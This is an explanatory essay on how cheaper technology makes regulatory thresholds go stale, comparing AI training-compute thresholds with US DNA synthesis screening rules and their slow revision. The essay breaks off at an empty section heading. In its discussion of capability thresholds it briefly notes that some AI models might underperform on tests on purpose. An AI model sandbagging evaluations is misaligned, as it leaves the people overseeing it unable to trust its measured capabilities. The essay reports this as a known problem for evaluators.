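# Keeping AI thresholds current as dangerous capabilities get cheaper, with the record of DNA synthesis screening

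## What is a threshold rule, and why does falling cost put it out of date?

A threshold rule attaches extra duties to activities above or below a set line, usually a number. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union must assess the risks they pose to society at large. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and moves on to slower, more thorough work only if it does. Both examples come from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which studies how regulators might apply such rules to artificial intelligence.

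Governments and companies now use thresholds for making DNA to order and for training advanced AI models, two technologies that could do harm on a very large scale in the wrong hands. Both have become cheaper. As a technology gets cheaper, an unchanged threshold can end up in the wrong place, and people may rely on it for years without noticing.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international agreements on AI, distinguishes strict thresholds, where a ban begins, from regulated thresholds, where licensing or monitoring begins. Three of the eight proposals it covers set both kinds for the amount of computation used to train a model, and in all three the ban starts at a hundred times the amount that triggers licensing or monitoring.

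### Measuring something other than the danger

Some industries set limits directly on the risk of harm. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such a limit a risk threshold and regard it as the ideal in principle.

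They also think nobody can yet apply one reliably to AI. Such a rule might require that a model not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Enforcing it would require estimating that chance with and without the model, but AI has little history of accidents to learn from and can go wrong in an enormous number of ways. A company that wants to release its model would also have a strong incentive to produce a low estimate.

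People who write rules use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the danger the rule is about. A speed limit, for example, is meant to reduce the chance that a driver kills somebody. A police officer can't measure that chance but can measure speed.

Heim and Koessler set out what a proxy needs if a regulator is to lean on it. It has to track the danger. The regulator has to be able to measure it cheaply, and early, before the risky thing has happened. It should be hard to game, in the sense that anyone who pushes the measured number down also brings the danger down. Outsiders should be able to check the figure without learning trade secrets. They add one more property, which concerns fairness more than accuracy: the number should rise with the money spent, so that the duties fall on rich organisations and spare students and start-ups. (This last one is the most exposed to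 falling prices, for obvious reasons.)

These requirements conflict because measures that track danger closely tend to be slow and expensive, while those anyone can read off a form tend to track it loosely. Heim and Koessler propose matching the duty to how closely the measure tracks danger. A crude measure should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the government or running further tests, and a closer one can justify duties that cost a lot or stop a project.

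### DNA orders and AI models

DNA and RNA are chains of small units called nucleotides, and the order of the units, the sequence, carries the genetic information. A laboratory that needs a particular stretch can send the sequence as a computer file to a provider, a company that makes DNA or RNA to order, and receive the physical material back. Researchers use this service to develop vaccines and treatments, and the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) also lists uses in recycling, energy production and new materials. The same service could supply part of a dangerous pathogen. Synthesis screening is the practice of checking orders, and the customers who place them, before the provider fills them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, explain that orders are checked at this stage because it is when a design that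 has existed only as data becomes physical material, and researchers still consider it the main point at which someone can intercept misuse. A screener compares the order with sequences of concern, stretches of DNA or RNA that a screening rule links to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The threshold is the screening length, the shortest stretch that a rule requires providers to check, which in the United States used to be 200 nucleotides and is now 50. Length is easy to measure, and a provider knows it before making anything, but it is a rough guide to danger because what a stretch of DNA can do depends on its sequence.

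An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers by exposing the model to data, and is often the most calculation-heavy part of building a model, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide written for the US Congress. Inference means running the finished model by giving it an input, such as a question, to get an output. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Its usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

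FLOP is a total count of operations and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for AI, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (19 followed by 19 zeros) in a week. At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would need a full week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. In practice it would take more chips, because they do not run at full speed all week.

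A compute threshold is a rule that takes effect when the compute used to train a model passes a set number of FLOP. It does well on most of the requirements above. A developer works out the total compute before spending millions of dollars on a training run, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model.

A capability threshold is a rule that takes effect when tests show, or experts judge it likely, that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as giving real help to someone trying to acquire a biological weapon. AI companies have written such thresholds into their own safety policies, typically as what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments, in which the company takes specified measures if a model reaches the threshold. What a model can do is much more closely tied to the danger than the amount of computation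 used to train it. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, a test that fails to find an ability does not prove its absence, and a developer can pick easy tests. Some models might also underperform on purpose. Koessler and colleagues stress that ability is a proxy too, since the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, what means they have, and how well prepared everyone else is.

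Compute is a less direct measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors on its training task, fewer errors tend to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk, but each link has exceptions. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), concludes that thresholds with a hard-coded number are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what the number is for. They argue that regulators should use it as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, and should base decisions about safeguards on capability tests and risk assessments.

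That reply seems right, but it works only if the models worth examining are above the threshold, because nobody looks more closely at the ones below it.

### What falling cost does to the line

AI training gets cheaper in two ways, which cause different problems. Algorithmic efficiency improves as developers find better model designs and training methods, so they need less compute to reach the same performance. Price-performance, the amount of compute a given sum of money buys, improves as chips get better.

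As algorithms become more efficient, a new model trained with less compute than the threshold can be as dangerous as an older one that exceeded it, yet its developer has no obligations to the regulator. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that the threshold must therefore come down. It also concludes that no threshold would be workable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

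Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game because a developer who uses less of it, with the same methods, ends up with a weaker model. But methods improve across the whole field, so a compute threshold can go out of date even if no developer tries to game it.

Better price-performance, by contrast, leaves each model above the line as dangerous as it was but lets more people build one. Since risk depends partly on how many people with bad intentions have access, the total danger can grow every year even if the line still marks the right level of ability. A regulator with the staff to supervise five developers may also end up with fifty.

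Falling cost also lets an activity move to where the rule does not apply. The clearest case is the benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that rules on commercial providers do not cover these machines. A 2023 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, gave their growing number as one reason for revising the 2010 screening guidance. In AI, training could move to small clusters of chips that nobody monitors. Some of the work can also move from training to running the model, because extra compute at that stage lets it solve harder problems. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate that stage, finds that the compute thresholds it reviews leave it out entirely.

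All of these leave a rule covering too little. A rule can also come to cover too much, as ordinary, harmless activity rises above the line. A US executive order of 2023 asked developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. As of July 2024 no developer had officially reported one, and a year or so later the largest training runs had probably passed that number, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The first models over such a line are the ones the rule was meant to catch. The trouble starts a few years later, when the same amount of compute is affordable and unremarkable commercial and academic models cross the line too. Each of them brings paperwork for its developer and takes up some of the regulator's attention. DNA screening has a similar problem when the screening length is shortened. More routine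 orders come under the check, and short stretches turn up in harmless organisms more often than long ones, so a provider has more false alarms to sort through.

A compute threshold can become too high and too low at the same time. Suppose that over three years developers learn to reach some dangerous ability with a tenth of the compute, while chips get cheap enough that hundreds of small firms train models above the threshold. The regulator would need to divide the threshold by ten to keep covering the dangerous ability, but raise it to keep the burden on a few large developers. Heim and Koessler find arguments for moving a compute threshold in each direction. Algorithmic efficiency alone causes part of the conflict, because it lowers the compute needed for a given ability and puts that ability within reach of more developers.

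Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose, which rules do not always make clear. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall as methods improve, while one meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day, whatever they can do, should rise. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends the second approach, using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of ability through years of algorithmic progress becomes increasingly hard. The drawback is that a model drops out of scope once enough others have overtaken it, even though it is as capable as before.

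If hospitals, software companies and police forces have adapted, an ability that was alarming when it was new may pose less risk by the time it is common. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the pace of improvement in algorithmic efficiency as an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. The threshold could fall more slowly, or even rise if defences improve enough. Somebody with the authority to change it needs current information about both the technology and the defences to decide which applies.

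## How much cheaper has making DNA become, and who can do it now?

Most of what the public knows about DNA prices comes from a series that one person keeps. Carlson (2022) started it in the summer of 2000, as a research fellow at an institute in Berkeley, by telephoning people in the industry and searching journal articles and technical notes for numbers. He has gathered later figures in the same way, and says their quality depends mainly on how little the industry publishes and how much time he can spare. They are the prices customers pay, which have frequently been lower than what the DNA cost to make. (Some of the companies that sold below cost went bankrupt.)

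The series tracks the prices of short DNA strands and gene-length DNA. Short strands, which biologists call oligos, are single chains, often shorter than 60 nucleotides. Nearly every molecular biology laboratory uses them for routine work such as reading or copying DNA. Gene-length DNA is double-stranded and typically hundreds to thousands of units long, and manufacturers assemble it from short strands. Carlson gives both prices in US dollars per base, which is one unit of a single strand. Sellers of genes often quote a price per base pair, which is one unit of the double strand. For the same product, the price per base pair is twice the price per base.

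| Year | Short strands (US$ per base) | Gene-length DNA (US$ per base) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 0.30 | – |
| 2003 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
| 2006 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2010 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 2012 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 2014 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 2016 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2017 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Gene-length DNA became 200 times cheaper between 2003 and 2017, halving in price about every 22 months. The price had already been falling before then, and *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) puts it at about $25 per base pair in 1999. In proportional terms, over half of the fall from 2003 to 2017 came after the US government issued its first screening guidance in 2010, when gene-length DNA cost 35 cents per base.

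By contrast, the price of short strands had fallen to 6 cents a base by 2012 and dropped only one more cent over the next five years.

By 2016 a base of finished gene cost less than a base of short strand, even though genes are made of short strands. Carlson's later update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), explains why. Manufacturers used to assemble genes from strands they made in fairly large volumes on columns, and the short-strand prices in the table are for that kind. Now they can use strands made in tiny volumes on arrays. People in the industry claim prices from $0.00001 to $0.001 per base for these strands, but Carlson finds the real figure difficult to pin down. The sharpest drop in the table, from 15 cents to 3 cents in two years, probably reflects this change of method.

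The newest prices do not continue the trend. In January 2026 the provider Elegen advertised gene-length DNA from $0.07 per base pair, and from $0.12 for genes delivered in a form that cells can copy. That is 3.5 and 6 cents per base, above Carlson's 2 cents for 2017. *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, from the European think tank CFG, gives 10 to 30 euro cents per nucleotide. These prices are not directly comparable, since Elegen sells long and difficult sequences and Carlson's figure may reflect the cheapest simple ones. Still, it is hard to find a public price for gene-length DNA that is clearly lower than Carlson's.

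Carlson never expected the price of synthetic DNA to fall forever. For decades each better computer chip needed more transistors, so demand for transistors grew with every improvement. By contrast, a company that has settled on a DNA design needs, in principle, only one copy to make billions of dollars' worth of product, and then stops ordering. Demand for synthetic DNA did grow, but prices fell about as fast, and he estimates that the industry's total revenue hardly rose in ten years. Many providers closed or sold themselves to larger firms, and thin margins left the rest little to spend on checking orders. Prices could even rise once the survivors stop selling at a loss. "There is no technological determinism here," he writes. Reading DNA has become far cheaper. According to CFG, the price of reading one human genome fell from €1 million in 2007 to between €100 and €200. A claim that DNA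 technology is getting exponentially cheaper may therefore be true of reading DNA but not of synthesizing it.

### Who sells it, and who can buy

Providers take orders through their websites and often deliver within days. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in supply from specialised institutions to a worldwide network, from which universities, companies and even community laboratories can order complex pieces of DNA.

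The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva body that promotes screening, published the first public map of that network in 2025. It lists more than 700 companies, including resellers and distributors. Namdeo and Ameneiros (2026), in *India's DNA synthesis landscape*, use the same map to count the companies that make DNA or RNA to order in the country where they are based: 111 in the United States, 77 in China and 31 in India. They put India's share at about 9 percent, which implies a world total of roughly 340, about half the number listed.

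The difference affects who would have to follow a rule. Of the 59 Indian companies in the trade, 21 are third-party vendors, many of which resell products from large, mostly American manufacturers. A buyer in Delhi may order from a local firm while a factory in the United States makes the product. The total also overstates access in some places. According to *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (2026), much of Africa's market depends on suppliers outside the region.

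Gene-length DNA comes from a smaller group of roughly 200 providers, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. China has 33 percent of them, the United States 25 percent and the European Union 11 percent, so regulators in those three places could together reach about 70 percent. Across all 700 or so DNA providers, Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 have screening that an outsider can identify from public information, though others may screen orders without advertising it.

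Sales figures suggest that genes were, if anything, catching up with short strands by 2014, though people sometimes describe the market as shifting towards short strands. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that most companies already sold short strands in 2006, when gene-length DNA was still a small part of the market. For 2014, Carlson's post *On DNA and Transistors* reproduces an estimate by the market research firm Frost & Sullivan of $241 million for short strands and $137 million for genes.

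Buyers can now do more with short strands of DNA. The 2010 guidance left these out, partly because building anything dangerous from them was much harder than starting from gene-length DNA. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), by Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, cites new published techniques for building long DNA from short pieces and concludes that checking gene-length orders alone is no longer enough. By then, the price of ordinary short strands had been nearly flat for years. A regulator who watched only that price would have missed the change, just as one who watched only chip prices would miss gains in algorithmic efficiency.

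### Machines for the laboratory bench

Benchtop synthesizers that make short strands of DNA have been sold for decades. Older models need hazardous chemicals and a trained operator, so laboratories tend to share them in central facilities. A newer kind builds the strand with enzymes in a water-based solution, which makes the machine easier to run and maintain. DNA Script, a French company, launched the first of these in 2021.

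Carter, Yassif and Isaac (2023) interviewed more than 30 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative report *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*. The benchtop machines then on sale could reliably make strands of up to 200 bases. They judged it very likely that within two to five years the best machines would automatically produce double-stranded DNA of 5,000 to 7,000 base pairs, enough for one or several genes. They thought 10,000 base pairs possible within five to ten years, and full automation beyond that length unlikely for at least a decade.

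A year and a half later, IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) gave a lower limit for the machines on the market, about 120 bases. It lists DNA Script's machine at $292,000. The BioXp 9600, from the American company Telesis Bio, cost $418,700 and only joined ready-made strands. IFP also worked with forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus, whose combined estimates were as follows.

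| Question | Middle estimate | Middle half of the forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First machine that makes 5,000 base pairs | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| First machine that makes 10,000 base pairs | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| Price of the cheapest 5,000-base-pair machine in 2030 | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
| 5,000-base-pair machines sold worldwide by 2030 | 54 | 11 to 172 |

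The forecasters expected the first 5,000-base-pair machine a few months after the end of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's window, so the two assessments differ less than they seem to. Even if the technology arrives on time, the forecasters expected the world to buy only a few dozen of the machines by 2030, each costing about as much as a house.

Evidence from 2026 is thin. Rossa (2026), in *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, written with the research group Apart Research, found nine vendors with machines on sale or in late development as of April. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that benchtop devices can now assemble pieces several thousand base pairs long. But Telesis Bio had already reported 7,200 base pairs with its strand-joining machine when the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report came out, so this alone does not show that a machine can yet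 do the whole process. Nobody seems to publish a count of the machines in use.

The experts Carter and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether many laboratories would want their own DNA synthesis machine. A machine saves days of shipping time and can keep a company's sequences private. But DNA providers are cheap and reliable, and they can adopt the same enzymes and robotics in their own factories. IFP notes that some already sell at or below cost, which leaves a newcomer little room to undercut them. Most interviewees expected the machines to stay mainly in well-funded laboratories for the foreseeable future.

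So far, ordering DNA from suppliers has spread access far more than DNA synthesis machines have. Few safeguards are in place if that changes. US guidance has covered the machines only since 2023, and as far as Sentinel Bio can tell, no one works full-time on securing them.

### Is DNA the hard part?

The price of DNA matters less to security if access to it was never what stopped people. Epstein and colleagues report that when the 2010 guidance appeared, some critics doubted that cheaper DNA and freely available sequence data had raised the threat by much. They argued that a novice would still lack tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice and cannot fully write down.

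The history partly fits their view. IFP, which argues for mandatory screening, acknowledges that there is no known case of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. But there could also be no cases because few people have tried, or because some gave up for fear of being caught, so the record doesn't show how much of the protection comes from a lack of skill.

Most of the people interviewed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report thought that widespread benchtop DNA synthesis machines would remove a real hurdle for somebody with bad intentions. Nearly all agreed that serious technical hurdles would remain. A few said that a group skilled enough to overcome those would have little trouble getting DNA anyway.

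Supporters of screening can accept nearly all of this. IFP and its research partners spent several months comparing synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places where someone might intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Their reasons have little to do with difficulty. Almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen uses synthetic DNA at some point. A DNA order also reveals what the customer wants as well as who the customer is, whereas an order for pipettes reveals only the second. And the companies that make gene-length DNA are few enough to regulate. A skill is much harder to intercept, since a person who has it carries it around. (Contract laboratories do sell skilled work by the job, and Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on those.)

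The two camps are largely answering different questions. The critics ask which step is hardest for an attacker, and supporters of screening ask at which step someone can refuse. But they do disagree about the effect of cheaper DNA. A would-be attacker needs both the material and the skill, so the number of capable people depends mostly on whichever is scarcer. While skill is scarcer, cheaper DNA adds few capable people, and the critics are right not to worry much about Carlson's curve. If skill became common, access to DNA would be one of the main obstacles left, and a screening rule would matter much more than when it was written. On this reading, the critics' argument is a reason to watch skill more closely than price, but not a reason to drop screening.

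Skill seems to be getting less scarce, though nobody has a data series for it like Carlson's. Carter and colleagues expected each technical hurdle to shrink as legitimate researchers publish better methods. The new machines also do some of the handwork, at least for making the DNA itself. Berman's *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) adds AI to these factors and concludes that together they have made the risk hard to dismiss.

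The evidence on AI is stronger for design than for work at the bench. Zakaria and colleagues point to programs that predict protein structures almost as accurately as experiments do, and to the Evo models, which were trained on genomes and have helped researchers design new viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers made those viruses and found that they worked. This shows that AI can do part of the design work that used to need a specialist. But trained scientists did the laboratory work, so this is weak evidence on whether AI can pass on the kind of knowledge the critics had in mind.

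On that narrower question, the published arguments are cautious. Berman writes that chatbots "may lower barriers to entry", and IFP writes that the world is "approaching the point" where AI lets many more people carry out sophisticated laboratory work. Both describe a trend. The direct test is to give beginners the same harmless laboratory tasks, some with AI help and some without, and compare how many succeed. Even a large gap would not translate directly to a real attack, which involves many steps over a long time, but it would be evidence about the critics' claim, which a well-designed virus is not.

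AI could also weaken the other barrier, screening. Sentinel Bio wrote in November 2026 that many current screening protocols may be inadequate against AI agents unless they are updated further. It still backs screening, but says it would give the work lower priority if screening turned out to be less robust than it had hoped.

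## How did US screening rules change, and how late were they?

In 2002 three researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, Cello, Paul and Wimmer, reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without starting from existing virus. Wimmer told *The New York Times* that he meant the study as a warning. Epstein and colleagues, whose history of US screening policy runs from that paper to mid-2026, write that the result did not surprise specialists but changed the policy discussion. American law controlled dangerous pathogens mainly by restricting who could hold and ship them, and such controls weaken once people can order the DNA to make them.

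Two responses followed in 2004. In June the Harvard biologist George Church circulated a proposal that providers check every DNA order against the government's list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that people in the United States need official permission to hold. He also called for licensing the instruments that make DNA. In December Congress made it a crime to acquire, engineer or synthesize the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law also covered any virus containing more than 85 percent of the smallpox virus's gene sequence. That threshold was easy to calculate, but it arguably included the much milder virus used as the smallpox vaccine. Providers worried that filling a routine order could involve them in a serious felony.

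In June 2006 *The Guardian* reported that one of its journalists had bought a 78-unit fragment of the smallpox genome by mail order, after taking scientists' advice on how to keep it harmless. It also reported that many providers checked orders only sometimes or not at all, and that short strands in particular went unchecked. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, released a report on made-to-order pathogens. The board recommended mandatory common standards for checking orders and customers, with government funding only for researchers who bought from providers that met them. It also recommended repealing the smallpox provision because of the 85 percent line.

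In June 2007 the government set up a working group, which chose voluntary guidance over legislation. Guidance would be easy to revise as the science changed and would not require building a regulator. That October the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, and two partners published a study with more demanding options, such as requiring providers to use approved screening software. The options also covered companies that make short DNA strands and laboratories that own synthesis machines.

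### Voluntary guidance and the 200-nucleotide window

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) led the drafting of *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, which came out for public comment in November 2009. The draft applied to double-stranded DNA of at least 200 base pairs (200 nucleotides per strand).

Sequence screening drew more comments than any other topic in the draft. Some respondents thought the 200-base-pair minimum was too short to be practical and suggested 1,000. More said the figure had no scientific basis and that HHS should drop it because most providers already checked every order. The department agreed that the limit was "not scientifically justified". HHS's final guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), took effect on 13 October 2010 and recommended screening all orders of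 double-stranded DNA, however short.

HHS stopped using 200 nucleotides as the minimum size of an order that providers should check and made it the screening length within an order. For orders longer than 200 base pairs, it asked providers to use software that could find a sequence of concern as short as 200. One way was to divide the order into overlapping stretches, from nucleotide 1 to 200, then 2 to 201, and so on, and compare each with GenBank, a public database of known sequences. If the closest match to any stretch belonged to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the provider would look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

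HHS turned down two other requests, on reasonable grounds at the time. Some commenters wanted short single strands included. The department cited the burden on the companies selling them and the greater difficulty of misusing them, but promised to keep examining the issue. Others wanted providers to look for harmful sequences beyond those of regulated pathogens. HHS answered that biologists did not know enough about what makes a sequence dangerous to write criteria that every provider could apply in the same way. A National Academies study had reached much the same conclusion two months earlier. The sequences of concern were therefore those of select agents and, for exports, also those on the Commerce Control List, which names goods that need an export licence.

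The guidance was voluntary, but five years later the Venter Institute found that compliance was widespread. It repeated the advisory board's idea of a funding condition because federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of American customers for double-stranded DNA, so their purchases would give providers a strong incentive to comply.

The 2010 guidance also had a clause under which HHS would review it "on a regular basis" and revise it as necessary. The clause set no date for a review and no consequence for missing one.

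### Thirteen years to the next version

The guidance did not change while gene prices fell steeply, as Carlson recorded. In 2018 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) started a review of how the technology, the market and the threat had changed. That January, a Canadian team had published its construction of horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, which many specialists had thought infeasible. HHS held several meetings, and then the review lapsed.

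Revision of the guidance restarted on 26 August 2020, when HHS (2020) asked the public 25 questions about whether and how to change it. According to Epstein and colleagues' summary of the replies, respondents broadly supported a screening length of 40 to 50 base pairs, coverage of all kinds of synthetic strands, and attention to sequences from unregulated organisms. They also wanted HHS to supply a database of sequences of concern, partly because expert review of flagged orders made up a growing share of the cost of each sale as DNA got cheaper.

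The draft of 29 April 2022 went further than the eventual rule. It proposed a screening length of 50 nucleotides, or 20 when a customer ordered a large quantity, for single- and double-stranded DNA and RNA. Many respondents welcomed the shorter length. Many also warned about the cost of investigating more false alarms, and several found the new definition of a sequence of concern ambiguous.

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* came out on 13 October 2023, exactly thirteen years after the 2010 version took effect. It covered the same kinds of DNA and RNA as the draft, but it dropped the 20-nucleotide threshold and set the minimum length for screening at 200 nucleotides, recommending that this fall to 50 within three years. Some accounts, including the comparison in Epstein and colleagues, give 50 as the 2023 figure, but the published notice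 starts at 200.

Extending screening to single strands therefore changed little at first for ordinary short strands, which are often under 60 nucleotides long. For double-stranded DNA, the new guidance was slightly weaker on paper, since HHS had recommended in 2010 that providers screen orders of every length and now asked them to screen only those of 200 nucleotides or more. The practical gain depended on the second stage.

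Other parts of the guidance took effect at once. HHS addressed resellers, research institutions and individual users as well as providers, and included makers of benchtop synthesizers for the first time. It asked providers to keep treating sequences of regulated agents as sequences of concern, to add others known to contribute to disease or toxicity "as soon as it is practical", and to consider a customer's short orders together as well as one at a time. It also loosened its advice on keeping records, from the eight years it had recommended in 2010 to three, or longer if that was not too burdensome.

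Meanwhile, two states had tried to act without the federal government. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required providers to hold a state certificate, but its sponsors withdrew it after the state's technology industry group argued for a single federal rule. California passed a narrower law in 2022 requiring the California State University system to write purchasing guidance that favours providers with safeguards.

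### A funding condition, withdrawn and replaced

On 30 October 2023, 17 days after the new guidance, President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence. It told agencies that fund research to make synthetic DNA screening a condition of their grants, as the advisory board had proposed in 2006. OSTP published the resulting *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024 and a revised version that September.

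Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) summarizes the framework as six duties for a company that wanted to sell to federally funded researchers. The company had to declare publicly or to its customers that it followed the framework, check orders for sequences of concern, verify the customers who ordered them, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect its computer systems. Most of these duties came from the 2023 guidance. The new part was that researchers could lose access to a provider that did not make the declaration, although nobody would test whether it was true.

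From 26 April 2025, the framework would require federally funded researchers to buy from providers that had made the declaration. During 2026 those providers would move to a 50-nucleotide screening length and try to cover harmful sequences from unregulated organisms.

OSTP also narrowed its definition of a sequence of concern between the two versions. The April text covered any sequence found only in a regulated agent, as HHS had done in 2010 and 2023. After objections from companies and researchers, the September text covered only the genes of regulated agents that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity. A single revision can therefore tighten the length requirement while covering fewer sequences, so the screening length alone does not show how much a provider has to catch.

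The Biden order had also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, to define good screening, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop ways to stress-test it. Neither had produced those materials when the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

The framework's first date was 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the framework. ASPR, the HHS office responsible for the guidance, posted a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that an update would follow once the new framework was available. The deadline passed without a revision or replacement. In June 2026 Epstein and colleagues still called the way forward uncertain, and that month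 researchers, national security experts and former White House officials signed a letter calling for mandatory screening (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026).

The White House released the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. That was 15 months after the deadline and three weeks after the date by which HHS had wanted everyone to be screening at 50 nucleotides.

The new policy keeps the funding condition and replaces self-declaration with outside checks. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide by a company that trains research staff, people working with federal life sciences money will have to buy DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from companies on a public list, which HHS will maintain with the Department of Agriculture. To get on the list, a provider must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a NIST-verified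 screener, which may be a separate company. The provider must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years, the period HHS recommended in 2010.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screeners by trying to defeat them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes penalties that the earlier documents lacked. A false statement can count as fraud against the government, a violator can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

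The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the policy should be in full force in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the journal *Science*'s coverage, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

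Those doubts have some basis. NIST got a similar assignment in October 2023 and had not finished it when the order was revoked about 15 months later. It now has about 11 months for a larger job, though it isn't starting from scratch. Mehta and Hopkins refer to screening benchmarks that NIST has been developing.

### How long each change took

The table gives two figures for each lag, rounded to whole years. The first runs from the earliest public call for a change to the first final US document that adopted it, even as a recommendation. The second runs from the same call to October 2027, when the 2026 policy should be in full force. The starting dates come from the documents and history described above, so a lag would be longer if those sources missed an earlier call.

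| Change | First raised in public | First adopted | Lag (years) | Lag to October 2027 (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check orders for gene-length DNA | June 2004, Church's proposal | October 2010, guidance | 6 | 23 |
| Cover machines that make DNA in the laboratory | June 2004, Church's proposal | October 2023, guidance | 19 | 23 |
| Cover short single strands | June 2006, *Guardian* article | October 2023, guidance | 17 | 21 |
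| Make federal funding depend on buying from providers that screen | December 2006, advisory board | September 2024, revised framework | 18 | 21 |
| Require approved screening tools | October 2007, Venter Institute study | November 2026, policy | 19 | 20 |
| Look beyond the lists of regulated pathogens | January 2010, comments on the draft | October 2023, guidance | 14 | depends on NIST's list |
| Cut the screening length from 200 to about 50 | late 2020, replies to HHS | October 2023, guidance, for 2026 | 3 | 7 |
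| Make screening mandatory for all sales | December 2006, advisory board | not yet | 20 so far | – |

The screening length was the only change that consisted of a new number, and it took the least time. Deciding which products and buyers a rule should cover, and whether it should be mandatory, took longer. That contrast depends on the starting date, however. Commenters had already criticized the 200 figure in January 2010, though as a minimum order size, and counting from then would make the lag for screening length almost 14 years. Starting from 2020 is fairer, because HHS acted on the 2010 complaint within the year, and the 2020 replies were the first broad call for a shorter window.

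A long lag in the table doesn't always mean the government was late. People usually propose a safeguard before it is needed or practical, and the government is right to reject some of those proposals. HHS's 2010 reasoning on short strands was sound enough, and the new methods that weakened it came later, so part of the 17-year wait was sensible.

A stricter test is to measure the delay from when the government itself accepted that a rule needed review. OSTP opened its review in 2018, and HHS published the revised guidance five years later, in 2023. In 2025 the White House set itself a 90-day deadline and took 18 months. Counting from 2018, a 50-nucleotide requirement will have taken about nine years, and it will bind only researchers who take federal money. These delays are hard to blame on premature proposals, because officials had already agreed to the work.

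### Buyers the 2026 policy does not reach

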